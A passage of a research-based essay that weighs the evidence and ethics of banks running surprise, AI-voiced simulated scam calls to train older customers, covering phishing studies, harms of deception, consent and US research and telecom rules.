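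Training can change awareness, so this finding is mildly encouraging. But the experiment measured people only once and included no training. People who know more about scams may also be more cautious by temperament, and a lesson would not necessarily make others as cautious.

### Fake emails at home

In *Age-Related Vulnerabilities to Social-Engineering Attacks*, Oliveira, Rocha and colleagues studied 100 people aged 18 to 37 and 58 aged 62 to 89. For 21 days, they sent a fake phishing email to each person's own inbox every day, tailored to look credible, and used software to record which web pages the person visited. According to TED's *Why we fall for phishing emails and how we can protect ourselves*, 43% clicked at least once. At the end, participants looked at 21 other phishing emails and mostly thought they would be unlikely to click on them. The older group were more susceptible and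 less aware of it. This matters for recruitment, because people who think they are safe have little reason to sign up for training.

Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues (2024), in *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, sent 182 people aged 18 to 90 two fake emails a day for 30 days and recorded whether they opened the emails, clicked on the links or entered information. Participants also rated 40 emails, half of them genuine, in a laboratory test. Older people were more likely to fall for the fake emails and did worse on the test. People who did badly on the test were more likely to fall for the emails at home, but the correlation was only −0.21, so the scores accounted for about 4% of the differences in behaviour, too little for a bank to use such a test to decide who needs training.

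The effect of age was strongest among people who had both weak working memory (the ability to hold and use information for a few seconds) and APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. This pattern appeared both at home and in the laboratory, but the evidence is limited because only 46 participants carried the variant, their average age was 42, and the researchers tested seven cognitive measures.

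Laboratory results on age conflict. In *Phishing suspiciousness in older and younger adults*, only 12 of 193 participants never gave their login details to a fake website, and all 12 were aged 50 or over. Ten of the 12 already knew about phishing. Alberts and colleagues, whose training made people more suspicious without improving their judgement, found no reliable age difference in how well people told fake from genuine (d′). Recruitment may be one reason for the conflict, since Alberts and colleagues found their older participants, aged 54 to 81, through Prolific, a website where people do paid studies, and describe them as relatively high functioning.

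Their interactive training still seems to have worked less well for the older group:

| Interactive training | Scam emails judged correctly, before and after | Genuine emails judged correctly, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Younger adults | 69%, then 85% | 62%, then 48% |
| Older adults | 70%, then 77% | 56%, then 45% |

The older group gained seven points on scams and lost eleven on genuine emails. Neither change was statistically significant, with only about 36 people in each row, and in the analysis of d′ and response bias, training affected both age groups alike. Across the experiment, older adults were slightly less accurate than younger ones but more confident in their answers.

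### Strong emotion and failing memory

Even people who have learned a lesson well must use it while a scammer is exciting or frightening them. In *Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults*, Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues (2017) had 116 people aged 65 to 85 and 115 aged 30 to 40 play a rigged computer game for money. Some players lost a large sum and then kept winning small ones, to the sound of clapping. Others won a large sum and then kept losing, to the sound of booing. For the rest, little happened. After each of eight rounds, players saw a misleading advertisement and rated whether they believed its claim and how likely they were to buy the product.

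Players who became excited or upset were more willing to buy than players who stayed calm, but no more inclined to believe the advertisements. The effect was about as strong in the younger group as in the older, so the experiment gives no reason to think that emotion makes older people especially vulnerable. Older people were more willing to buy overall, but this difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for cognitive scores.

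The study is also weaker evidence than a randomised experiment usually provides, because its main analysis left out the 40% or so of players whom the game had not affected as intended. It therefore compared easily excited people in the emotional groups with people who stayed calm in the quiet group. People who get worked up over a game may also be keener shoppers, regardless of the experiment.

If the effect is real, teaching people to judge whether a claim is true won't be enough, because emotion changed what people wanted to do but not what they believed. Kircanski and colleagues recommend putting off financial decisions until one is calm. Hanging up and ringing back creates such a delay.

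Memory loss is a more serious obstacle. A debrief protects people only if they remember it, and the fear may outlast that memory. A woman with dementia could forget that the bank staged the call and remain uneasy whenever the phone rings. If the call claimed that her grandson had been in an accident, she might remember the accident and forget that it was invented. None of the training trials has examined this, and Pehlivanoglu and colleagues and Kircanski and colleagues both included only people who had passed a cognitive screening test.

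Early decline may be the riskiest stage. In *Mild Cognitive Decline Is a Risk Factor for Scam Vulnerability*, older people with and without cognitive decline scored about the same on a questionnaire about scam vulnerability. But among those with decline, people with better general cognition scored as more vulnerable. The researchers suggest that people with more severe decline have trouble understanding the situation at all. Someone in the early stages can still follow a scammer's story and make a payment. A questionnaire is weak evidence for this, but the finding fits the Rush experiment, where most people with dementia never got as far as a conversation.

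### Who took part, and who gained

Most of the people whom trials have trained are not the ones the fourth premise is about:

| Trial | Who took part | Who gained | Who gained little or was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace phishing tests | Employees | Staff in some trials, slightly | Retired people |
| Game in Uganda | Mobile money users | Mostly women | No separate results for people in their seventies |
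| ROLESafe | People over 50 at a community centre | Those who practised, at first | Only five of 144 were 80 or older |
| Burke and colleagues | A nationally representative panel | People with higher financial literacy or reasoning scores | The lowest third |
| Scheibe and colleagues | Past fraud victims, by phone | People who got a warning | People with no known history of fraud |
| Langton and colleagues | Recent victims of mail scams, by post | People who would have paid once | People who paid three times or more |

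The researchers who reached people at high risk used records to find known victims, then wrote to them or phoned them instead of waiting for volunteers. They taught with warnings, not simulated scams. An app or a public session is likely to attract people who are already careful. *The use of IT-safety and coping measures against cybercrimes among older adults*, an interview study in Hong Kong, quotes one such person on callers who ask you to guess who they are: "Just cut the line." That person would pass the bank's exercise but learn little from it.

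Unannounced calls select a different group, since they reach only people who answer calls from strangers. Letters may narrow the group further. In the Rush experiment, 12 of the 17 people who rang the number the fake agency had sent them showed no scepticism, compared with about half of those who answered a call. A bank could use such tests to find people who need help, but if it asks for consent first, it will again be testing volunteers.

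### Three customers

Loneliness may make people vulnerable to scams even when their memory is intact, but the evidence is mixed. Natalie Ebner, a psychologist at the University of Florida, says that unhappiness or loneliness is a risk factor for falling for online deception, particularly in the oldest people. However, loneliness did not predict accuracy in the experiment by Alberts and colleagues, and in the Rush experiment the people who fell for the call were no lonelier than the rest. Having nobody to talk to may matter more than feeling lonely, since payments in the postal inspectors' records were linked to a lack of social contact but not to loneliness.

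Training could reach the widower, because he can learn and remember the lesson, and he can be phoned even if he never visits a community centre. But a simulated emergency call is poor practice for the scam he may be most likely to meet, in which someone befriends him over several months. Ringing back doesn't help with that scam, because the woman he has fallen for will answer. The Ugandan routine tells people to consult someone they trust, which he may be unable to do. The exercise might help him most by giving him a number at the bank to ring before he sends money to anyone, and practice in ringing it.

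A woman with early dementia is a much worse candidate. She may agree to surprise calls in March and have no memory of agreeing by May. If a call then frightens her, she may forget the debrief within hours. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues suggest training the working memory of older people with the APOE4 variant, but they did not test whether this prevents fraud. Until someone tests this, the bank would protect her better by delaying unusual payments and, if she wants it, alerting a relative. The bank often won't know about a customer's diagnosis, so it should check shortly before any surprise call that the customer still remembers agreeing to it, and exclude anyone who doesn't.

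The third customer lost money to a scammer last month. She has good reason to want help, and the mailings to victims of mail scams show that teaching such people can reduce later payments. But she may not be easier to fool than anyone else. In the Rush experiment, 7 of the 56 people who reported a past fraud (12.5%) engaged with the fake agency without scepticism, compared with about 17% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some victims become wary, while others pay again, as many in the mail scammers' records did.

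A past victim has already experienced a real scam, so she doesn't need a simulated one to convince her that it could happen to her. Her bank can go through the scam call with her and have her practise, with full warning, the point at which she could have hung up. A surprise simulated call could seriously harm her. The Korean victims whom an Asia Business Daily reporter interviewed all blamed themselves, and one was still taking antidepressants about a year later and felt anxious whenever the phone rang.

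## Distrust, fear and shame

The bank's exercise could harm the 78-year-old woman even if it teaches her something. She might start hanging up on her doctor, or stop trusting the bank. The call might terrify her, and she might be ashamed afterwards of having believed it. If she sees through it, she might decide that no scammer could fool her. Researchers know a fair amount about whether training makes people doubt true information, less about how office workers feel after failing a phishing test, and almost nothing about how an older person feels after a fake call.

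### Doubting what is true

The largest body of evidence comes from games about false news. In Bad News, a free browser game that more than a million people have played, players spread misinformation and learn six techniques, such as impersonating people and stoking outrage. In the early studies, players rated false headlines as less reliable after the game than before, and the researchers concluded that the game worked.

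Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five studies of Bad News and a similar game, Go Viral!. They treated each point on the scale participants had used to rate headlines as a possible cut-off between "true" and "false", then plotted the share of true headlines accepted at each cut-off against the share of false ones accepted. The area under the resulting curve shows how well people tell true from false, however trusting or suspicious they are in general. Where the true and false headlines were comparable, the games did not improve this ability but made players more likely to call any headline false.

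The researchers argue that this could do more harm than good, because someone who doubts sound evidence about vaccines may suffer more than someone who believes a silly rumour about phone masts. The equivalent for scams would be someone ignoring a real call from the hospital.

Supporters of the games have replied with a meta-analysis. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that both games and videos made people better at telling misinformation from reliable news without making them more suspicious. Sander van der Linden co-wrote both this paper and the first evaluation of Bad News. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, considers the analysis rigorous but notes that all 33 experiments come from the same extended research group. If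 the group's false headlines are unrealistically easy to spot, people could get better at spotting them without getting better at spotting real misinformation.

The critics then re-examined one of the most favourable results, from 1,002 people in India whose ability to tell true headlines from false ones had improved by 0.45 standard deviations. Everyone in that study had judged one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so the second set might have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants but swapped the two sets for about half of them. Neither the participants' ability to tell true from false nor their suspicion detectably changed. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, which pools 30 experiments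 with 30,530 people, mostly supports the critics. It found that inoculation and media literacy training made people more suspicious but no better at telling true from false.

These results don't settle the dispute, but one experiment that Seabrooke and colleagues list suggests that designers can reduce the suspicion an exercise adds. Among 2,558 people, those who only played Bad News became more suspicious by 0.35 standard deviations. Those who also did exercises with feedback became more suspicious by 0.16, and their discrimination improved very slightly. The evidence for adding feedback is modest, because feedback alone had no detectable effect in the pooled analysis.

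Other ways of fighting misinformation have a similar side effect. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong social media posts with fact-checks, tips on judging news, or news coverage of misinformation. A control group saw none of these. Everyone then rated the accuracy of three true claims and two invented ones from 1 to 4.

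In the United States, five of the six kinds of post reduced belief in the invented claims, by 0.14 to 0.37 points. But four of the six also reduced belief in the true claims, by 0.10 to 0.13 points, or less than a fifth of a standard deviation. The posts had a similar side effect in Poland and no significant effects in Hong Kong. A week later, neither effect remained among the American participants. Most of the posts had no effect on trust in institutions such as the government, scientists and the media. The tips on spotting fake news, which most resemble a list of scam signs, did not significantly increase doubts about true claims in the United States or Poland.

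*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, suggests that the added scepticism may come from study design, such as showing people more false items than true ones. That can't explain the results of Hoes and colleagues, who used more true claims than false ones. But it fits a bank's programme quite well if every exercise is a scam, because customers then practise only saying no.

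People may not need much encouragement to doubt. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries, found that people were already slightly better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news.

The fraud trials that checked for distrust are more reassuring. Robb and Wendel's trained participants rejected fewer genuine messages than untrained people, Ugandans who played the game saved more through mobile money, and Burke's two lessons left people as interested in genuine investments as before. In India, the extra wariness after ShieldUp! faded within three weeks. The main exception is the email training tested by Alberts and colleagues, which made people reject more genuine emails. Overall, announced training seems to add little lasting distrust, especially when it includes genuine examples. There is no such evidence for unannounced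 calls, because none of the trials with an AI scammer recorded how people responded to genuine calls afterwards.

A bank could test whether simulated scam calls make customers more likely to ignore genuine ones, since its fraud team sometimes rings customers without warning. It could give simulated calls to a random half of its volunteers, then compare how many people in each half picked up, rang back or ignored the next genuine alert. Ringing back would count as a success. Ignoring the alert would count as a harm, and the customer could lose a lot of money if a criminal was emptying the account at the time.

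### A fake bonus and a fake outbreak

People may also lose trust in whoever runs the test. On 14 December 2020, staff at GoDaddy, an American company that registers internet domains, got an email from Happyholiday@Godaddy.com. The Copper Courier, an Arizona news site, reports that the email promised a $650 bonus because the company could not hold its annual party, and asked staff to fill in their details by that Friday. The email was a phishing test, and about 500 people failed it. The company had already told staff that they would get no bonus that year, according to The Hill's *GoDaddy uses fake holiday bonus notification to test employees on email phishing*.

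GoDaddy apologised. Its spokesman said that the test "mimicked real attempts in play today" but that the company needed to be more sensitive to its employees, NDTV reports. The defence is partly fair, because criminals do offer fake bonuses. But GoDaddy's staff had reason to be angry with their employer, which had withheld a real bonus, rather than with a criminal. The sender's address also appeared to be the company's own, so checking it, as most training advises, would have misled them.

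On Sunday 18 August 2024, staff at the University of California, Santa Cruz, got an email headed "Emergency Notification: Ebola Virus Case on Campus". It said an employee had caught the virus after visiting South Africa. The university's information security team had sent it as a phishing test. Alicia Riley, a public health researcher there, told Lookout, a local news site, that she believed it at first. She thought it through, checked with colleagues and with a friend who had worked on the Ebola outbreak in Liberia, and reported the email. A few hours later she got a reply that began "Good news" and congratulated her on spotting a simulation. She wrote back that the choice of topic was irresponsible and fed racism about infectious diseases.

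The security chief, Brian Hall, apologised to the whole campus the next day. He wrote that the email had caused "unnecessary panic, potentially undermining trust in public health messaging". In *Update on phishing scams and cybersecurity*, Hughey (2024), the dean of undergraduate education, wrote to staff that the team had based the simulation on a real incident and was reviewing its processes.

Riley did what a trainer would want and was still upset, so counting only the people who fail a test will miss some of the harm. Workplace tests usually debrief only people who click, so anyone who read the subject line and closed the email could have gone on believing that Ebola had reached the campus. The health centre tried to correct this the same day with a notice, UC Santa Cruz's *Phishing email with misleading health information* (2024).

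A phone call has the same flaw. If the woman hangs up on the fake grandson after ten seconds, as she should, but can't reach the real one because he is in a lecture, she has passed the test but may spend the afternoon in fear. The bank would have to contact everyone within minutes of the call, including those who hung up, in a way they would believe. In *Informing, simulating experience, or both*, a Dutch ministry that tested its staff debriefed all of them the day after the last email and assured them that entering personal details would have no consequences. That delay may be acceptable after an email about a password, but it would be cruel to let someone believe for a day that a relative had been in a crash.

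CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, advises employers not to run phishing tests in secret, because staff who feel watched come to see the security team as the enemy. This is plausible and fits GoDaddy's experience. However, CREST's summary of its own research project on simulated phishing says that some claims about lost trust had never been directly tested. Two embarrassing cases can't show how often tests damage trust, because tests that staff barely notice don't make the news.

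### Stress after failing

*Simulated Stress* (Schöps, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2024) measured how staff felt at a manufacturer that sent unannounced fake emails to more than 16,000 employees in January 2023. About 27% clicked on the link and 18% reported the email. Both groups immediately saw an invitation to a short questionnaire, which 408 people completed.

| Average answer | Clicked (309 people) | Reported (99 people) |
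|---|---|---|
| Stress right now (1 to 10) | 5.40 | 3.39 |
| Stress on an average working day (1 to 10) | 5.50 | 4.81 |
| Change in stress since clicking or reporting (0 = none) | +0.25 | −0.23 |
| Confidence in handling phishing (1 to 5) | 3.56 | 4.10 |

The researchers emphasise the two-point gap in current stress between people who had clicked and people who had reported the email. Much of this gap seems to exist because those who reported it were much less stressed than on an average working day. Those who clicked were no more stressed than usual, though they said they felt slightly more stressed than before.

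The averages may hide a few people whom the test upset badly. One person who clicked wrote, "I now feel worthless within the company". Of those who clicked or reported, only about one in 20 answered the questionnaire, and the most upset may have closed the page or suspected the questionnaire was another part of the test. The researchers asked only once, straight after the event, so they could not see how long the stress lasted.

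Of 21 employees interviewed, five said the campaign had caused them some stress and four had been angry after clicking. One felt ashamed, and two described colleagues who did. Yet all 21 viewed the campaign positively, and 84% of the 268 people who gave usable written answers thought it effective. Some may have been reluctant to criticise their employer, but the answers do not suggest widespread resentment. Only two people gave mistrust as a reason for thinking the campaign ineffective.

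It is unclear whether clicking lowered people's confidence or less confident people were more likely to click. Clicking probably did lower some people's confidence, since 18 of those who clicked said without being asked that it had shaken their belief in their own abilities. That could be useful to someone who had overestimated herself, but Schöps and colleagues cite research linking low confidence to less protective behaviour, so it could also do harm. The effect depends largely on whether the debrief gives the person something she can do next time.

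Several interviewees also thought staff should not talk about the campaign because that would spoil it. Schöps and colleagues worry that people who think this way might mistake a real attack for a test and fail to warn anyone. At home, the woman could get a real scam call, assume the bank was testing her and not mention it to her neighbour, whom the same criminal then calls.

Shame could do similar damage. An employee who clicks on a link has made a small mistake that thousands of colleagues also made, but the woman would have agreed to send money to a stranger because she thought she recognised her grandson's voice. If the exercise makes her ashamed of that, she may be less likely to tell anyone when a criminal really takes her savings. A bank can sometimes stop a payment, but only if it hears about it quickly.

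### Older people and fake calls

No published study appears to have measured distress in older people after a simulated scam call. The closest evidence comes from studies with other aims, such as the sensor trial in Amagasaki, which was designed to detect deception. The staff complaints that halted the calls at Arizona State University show that some people objected, but not how upset they were.

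The Rush experiment with the invented government agency involved the oldest participants. In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, the agency claimed to handle files essential to people's Social Security and Medicare benefits. Its letters, sent on 6 October and 5 November 2021, warned of a possible breach. Unless someone reassured them in between, people who believed the first letter had a month to worry about their pension and health insurance before the second arrived. Researchers would need to measure this worry, which is a different harm from the shock of a phone call. They would miss it if they only asked people how stressed they felt right after the call.

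Some of the people who played the target in the ROLESafe trial, an announced simulation, disliked it even though they knew that the scammer was an AI system. One told Deng and colleagues, "He was trying to scam me and I felt unhappy," but also said that anyone who tried the same scam in future wouldn't succeed, so people can feel discomfort and still feel that they have learned something. Others were afraid that they might really fall for it and did not want to learn that way. Deng and colleagues had restricted the model to a fixed list of tricks partly to avoid causing unforeseen harm. The participants' comments come from interviews, and the researchers did not measure distress.

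### The confidence of people who pass

Someone who hangs up on a simulated scammer posing as her grandson will probably feel pleased with herself. Schöps and colleagues interviewed 21 employees about a simulated phishing campaign, and eight said it had made them more confident. One felt "very secure" because they had made no mistakes so far. But at UC San Diego Health, hundreds of people made no mistakes on the first seven simulated phishing emails and then clicked on the eighth.

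People learn little about their own risk from passing one simulated scam test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a bank's customers have a 5% chance of falling for any given scam call and the other half have a 25% chance. If everyone gets one simulated call, the average risk among those who pass is 13.8%, compared with 15% among all customers. Passing should therefore barely change anyone's estimate of her own risk, but "You spotted the scam!" sounds like proof that she can spot others.

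*Good News about Bad News* found that playing the game made people more confident in their judgements. But an analysis using Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's method, which separates ability from suspicion, found no detectable improvement in how well players told true headlines from false ones. Alberts and colleagues found the same combination with scam emails. An exercise that congratulates people who pass could therefore make some of them easier to fool, particularly if they trust their own ears and stop ringing back to check.

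The bank can reduce this risk by praising what the woman did and saying nothing about her skill at spotting scams. "You hung up and rang your grandson, and that works even when the caller is convincing" gives her a reason to do it again. A score out of 100, like the one ImmuniFraug gives students, encourages her to think she has a talent.

### How frightening a useful exercise has to be

Some of the employees Schöps and colleagues interviewed thought the shock made the test effective, and one wanted several emails a week to cause stress. There is little evidence for this, and adding a reminder of danger did not make Maertens and colleagues' lesson more effective. *A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company (2023)*, a case study of one small or medium-sized firm, suggests that staff did better in phishing tests when the awareness campaign was pleasant. That is also weak evidence,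 but it counts against the employees' view.

Fear may also interfere with the lesson. Schöps and colleagues review research suggesting that stress during learning impairs memory, and that stress beforehand helps people remember the emotional parts of an experience at the expense of the neutral parts. If so, the woman would remember the sobbing better than the advice. This is another reason to tell her at once that her grandson is safe and leave the lesson until the next morning.

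A skill practised calmly may fail in a frightening call, but the bank can include some of the pressures of such a call in its simulations without using them all. A fake official who says her account will close in ten minutes and keeps talking over her lets the woman practise hanging up on someone insistent. That is uncomfortable, but nobody she loves seems to be in danger. She could practise for the family emergency scam knowing that it is an exercise, with a stranger's voice as the grandson, and stop whenever she liked. Or she could play a helper who talks a neighbour out of paying. Some helpers in the ROLESafe trial were disappointed when they couldn't persuade the simulated victim, but none of them had to believe that a relative was hurt.

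It is unknown whether people who practise under this milder pressure would cope with a call like the one Del Mastro got. A bank could randomly assign volunteers to the milder version or to the surprise emergency call and compare how much each group later loses to scams. It should also ask both groups, a day and a month after the exercise, how they are sleeping and whether they still answer the phone.

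A rough calculation shows why those questions matter. If surprise calls prevented losses as well as the Ugandan game did, the bank would have to call about 71 customers to spare one of them a loss over six months. If the calls fooled people at the same rate as the Rush experiment, about 12 of the 71 would believe the caller. Upsetting 12 people for an hour may be justified if it saves one customer from losing her life savings. The case for the calls is much weaker if two or three of the 12 are still afraid of the phone a month later, especially if the milder exercise works nearly as well.

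## Deceiving people for their own protection

Even if surprise calls saved customers more than they cost them in fear, the bank would still be lying to the people it rings. The hardest case is a call in which an AI copy of her grandson's voice tells the 78-year-old woman that the police have arrested him and he needs bail money. The argument for such calls rests on four claims:

- People behave differently when they know that a call is a test.
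- Only a realistic test can teach people or measure how they would behave.
- The calls prevent more harm than they do.
- The people tested would agree if the bank asked them.

If people behave differently when they know they are being tested, and only realistic simulations work, the bank has to deceive its customers to protect them. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the deception does and whether the customers have agreed to it.

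### Whether the bank needs to deceive anyone

In a 2005 report by the firm MailFrontier, people correctly identified 83% of phishing emails but only 52% of genuine ones. The firm concluded that people assume an email is fake when in doubt. In *Designing Ethical Phishing Experiments*, Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz argue that these figures only show how suspicious people become when they know they are being tested, and that participants must not know they are in an experiment until it is over.

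But knowing that you are sorting emails for a test right now is very different from having agreed in March to a call at some point this year. CAIDA's *ethical phishing experiments have to lie?* (2009), a blog post from an internet research group, makes this objection to a 2007 paper by Jakobsson and Peter Finn. People who know that researchers are watching them for the next hour will probably act differently, but it is much less clear that they would for a year. The post also asks why researchers can't settle for a low estimate of how many people fall for phishing, since even that could influence policy.

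Defenders of secrecy can reply that asking for consent also changes who takes part, because careful people may be more willing to volunteer. That is a problem for researchers who want to know what share of the population would fall for a scam. Tu and colleagues were trying to measure this kind of thing when they rang 3,000 university staff without their consent. It is a much smaller problem for a bank that wants to teach customers who have signed up.

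The claim about realism is strongest when the aim is measurement. *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing* argues that tests on unsuspecting people give a better idea of how they really behave, because a laboratory differs from a normal workplace even when participants don't know what the researchers are studying. But researchers who run such tests give up some realism for ethical reasons. The university's personnel department strongly objected to Tu and colleagues using its name, so they invented a "W-2 Administration", after the US form that reports wages. They asked for only the last four digits of people's Social Security numbers. Two people who saw through the call said a genuine payroll office would have wanted the whole number. A bank would face similar limits, since its fake grandson could not take her money or keep her on the line for five hours.

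Training can work without deceiving people, since people in Uganda lost money less often after playing a game that they knew was a game. Surprise may still teach something extra, especially about scams that impersonate someone the victim trusts. Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz describe an experiment in which more than 70% of people entered their login details on a website after an email that seemed to come from a close friend, compared with 15% when the sender was a stranger. People plausibly learn more from feeling that effect in a surprise test than from hearing about it in an announced exercise, but no published trial appears to have compared surprise calls with announced ones, so a bank can't yet claim that surprise is necessary.

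### Whether the harm and the benefit balance

Based on the figures from the Rush experiment and the Ugandan game, 71 surprise calls would fool about 12 customers and spare one customer a loss. At least 11 of the people fooled would get no such benefit, and the bank can't make up for the distress it causes them by protecting someone else's savings.

But nobody knows in advance which customers the calls will frighten and which they will save from a loss. Each has about a 17% chance of a fright and a 1.4% chance of avoiding a loss. If that loss would be $38,500, the average that people aged 60 and over reported to the FBI, the expected saving is about $540 per customer. That is about $3,200 per fright, so the calls are worthwhile for anyone who would accept one such fright to avoid losing that much.

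That figure is probably far too high, because people who lose small sums seldom complain to the FBI. It also comes from comparing surprise calls with doing nothing. If an announced exercise prevented 90% as many losses without fooling anyone, the surprise would add only a tenth of the benefit but all of the fright. Surprise calls would then be worthwhile only for people who would rather be frightened than lose about $320.

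Whatever the right figure is, a fright will matter more to some people than to others. A woman whose grandson has been in prison may think no saving is worth that call, and she is entitled to refuse the gamble even though most other customers would take it.

### Whether people would agree if asked

The claim that people would agree is the weakest of the four, because the bank can ask them. A doctor operating on an unconscious patient has to presume consent, but the bank can contact its customers. If they would agree, the bank loses little by asking, and if many would refuse, the claim is false. Some of the older people whom Deng and colleagues interviewed did not want to learn by playing the target, even in an announced exercise.

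The bank could ask a separate sample of customers whether they would accept surprise calls, which would avoid alerting the people it plans to test. If 90% said yes, the bank would know that about one in ten of the people it plans to test would object to the deception, but it could find out which ones only by asking them.

People's approval afterwards is also poor evidence that deceiving them was acceptable. Those who have just learned that their grandson is safe may say they are glad of the lesson out of relief, while those who were most upset may refuse to answer questions.

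### Who has agreed to what

If her bank never asked for consent, the woman has no idea that it makes such calls. When a second voice tells her that the arrest was an exercise, she has good reason to think this is part of the scam. In 2018, Finn and the ethicist David Resnik accepted phishing experiments without full informed consent, provided that people could opt out beforehand, researchers kept the risks low and protected privacy, and a debrief followed. A chance to opt out is better than nothing, but it protects only customers who read the letter that offers it.

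A clause in the bank's terms would let the bank claim that she had agreed to fake scam calls. But she may have accepted the terms years ago, when refusing would have meant finding another bank. The bank could find out whether customers know about the clause by asking a sample of them if they have given permission for such calls. If most of them don't know, the clause protects only the bank.

Asking people to agree in advance to a deception at an unknown time is much better. According to The Asia Business Daily, the developers of Hamateomyeon, the Korean scam simulator, plan to do this before making surprise calls. But the value of the woman's agreement depends on what she has agreed to. If the bank says only "We may test you with simulated scams," she won't know that she might hear her grandson crying in a police station. The bank could list the kinds of story it uses and let her cross out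 any she doesn't want, without revealing which of the others will come or when.

Even then, she can't change her mind during the call. People in the ROLESafe trial could leave the chat at any time because they knew it was a simulation. The woman can hang up, but she will still think her grandson is under arrest. The bank should give her a number she can ring at any hour to find out whether the last call was a test. Ringing it is also close to the habit the bank wants to teach. The bank should not have the AI admit the truth whenever she asks, "Is this a test?", because a criminal could then answer yes and ask her to play along.

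The woman's daughter might want to sign her up without telling her. Federal research rules, published in the eCFR, let a "legally authorized representative" consent for someone else, but a daughter doesn't automatically qualify. If the woman can decide for herself, the decision is hers. If she can't, she may not be able to learn from the call or remember the debrief, so the bank should not call her. A relative's agreement doesn't justify the call in either case, though her daughter could help by being there for the debrief.

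Someone may also consent to the call and then forget agreeing to it. Consent authorises the call and softens the shock, because a woman who remembers agreeing will believe the debrief sooner and feel less betrayed. Forgetting doesn't necessarily cancel the authorisation, since people often make binding decisions about their future, and she may have wanted the call because it would catch her off guard. But forgetting does remove the protection against shock, which a monthly reminder that a call may come would restore.

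The grandson has to agree as well, since the bank would be copying his voice to frighten his grandmother. Most of the voice-cloning products Consumer Reports tried would have let the bank do this without his consent. Asking him reveals that his grandmother has signed up, so she must first agree to his being told. He then has to keep the planned call secret from her and answer his phone when she rings in a panic. The bank would also hold a copy of his voice that criminals could steal and use on the rest of his family. In the experiment with emails from friends, the researchers used a social network to find out who was friends with whom and made their emails look as if the friends had sent them, but people can more easily disown an email sent in their name than a call in their voice. Using a stranger's voice would avoid these problems.

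### What research ethics allows

US federal rules exempt some low-risk studies from most of the usual requirements, including full review by an institutional review board (IRB), the committee that approves research on people. Section 46.104(d)(3) exempts "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree beforehand. If the researchers deceive participants about the nature or purpose of the study, the exemption applies only if the participants agreed to take part after learning that they would be kept unaware of it or misled about it.

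This is close to what the bank's customers would sign. HHS's *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017), from an advisory committee to the US health department, explains that the exemption is for research in which the risk is low and prospective agreement respects people's autonomy. The intervention must also be brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to have a significant lasting effect, and the researcher must have no reason to think that people will find it offensive or embarrassing. Solving puzzles in a noisy room qualifies, but a fake call from a grandson in custody almost certainly doesn't, because researchers have good reason to expect embarrassment.

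Research that fails to qualify can still go ahead if an IRB approves it. Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* lists the conditions for waiving or altering consent:

- The research involves no more than minimal risk.
- The change does not harm people's rights or welfare.
- The researchers could not practicably do the study otherwise.
- The researchers give people the relevant information afterwards whenever possible.

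Tu and colleagues had IRB approval for their study. When staff complained, the board reviewed the study and decided that its benefits outweighed the harm. A bank that recruits volunteers would find it hard to argue that asking people for consent is impracticable.

"Minimal risk" means that the expected harm or discomfort is no greater than people ordinarily face in daily life or in routine examinations. A harmless imitation of a scam call doesn't qualify just because real scam calls are now part of daily life. If it did, researchers could imitate any crime once it became common enough. Most people also don't ordinarily hear what sounds like a relative sobbing in a police station, even if they get a fake call about a parcel every week.

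Psychologists have a stricter rule. Standard 8.07 of the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017) allows deception only if the study has significant value and no effective alternative without deception is feasible. Psychologists must explain the deception as early as they can and let people withdraw their data. They may not deceive people about research that they can reasonably expect to cause severe emotional distress, however valuable the results. A fake email about a parcel could pass this test, but the arrest call probably could not. The Ugandan game also makes it harder to argue that no honest alternative exists. The association was still revising the code in August 2026, according to its *Ethics Committee Presents*.

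University rules make the debrief compulsory. The University of Arizona's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* (2024) requires researchers to explain what they were testing, how they deceived people and why they had to. BYU's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* adds that researchers must watch for distress and respond to it.

In their 2007 paper, however, Finn and Jakobsson suggested that a debrief after a realistic phishing study might do harm, and that this could justify leaving it out. CAIDA replied that the argument defeats itself, because it uses people's anger at being deceived as a reason to go on deceiving them. Finn and Jakobsson have a point about an email that someone deleted without a thought, since the debrief may be the only upsetting part. But their argument fails for the arrest call, because without a debrief the woman would go on believing that her grandson was in jail.

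Tu and colleagues debriefed only people who entered digits. Another 108 people pressed 1 to continue but entered nothing, so their calls ended without an explanation. Many of them had heard that the tax authority was suing them. The researchers had told the university's security team about the study, so anyone who reported the call there could get reassurance. People who didn't report it got no reassurance, which is another reason for the bank to debrief people who hang up.

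A bank that trains its own customers may not have to follow any of these rules. The federal rules cover research that federal agencies conduct or support, and they define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to general knowledge. CAIDA noted in 2009 that companies tested their own staff without such approval. A bank could therefore face more scrutiny for working with a federally funded university to find out whether its calls did harm than for never checking. Either way, it would do better to ask an independent committee to review the programme.

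### What the law says about AI test calls

In February 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a 1991 law on automated calls. Callers who use them therefore need the prior express consent of the person they call. Steptoe's *FCC Bans Robocalls Using AI-Generated Voices* quotes the commission's concern that a cloned voice can convince people that a family member needs something from them, which is what the arrest call would do.

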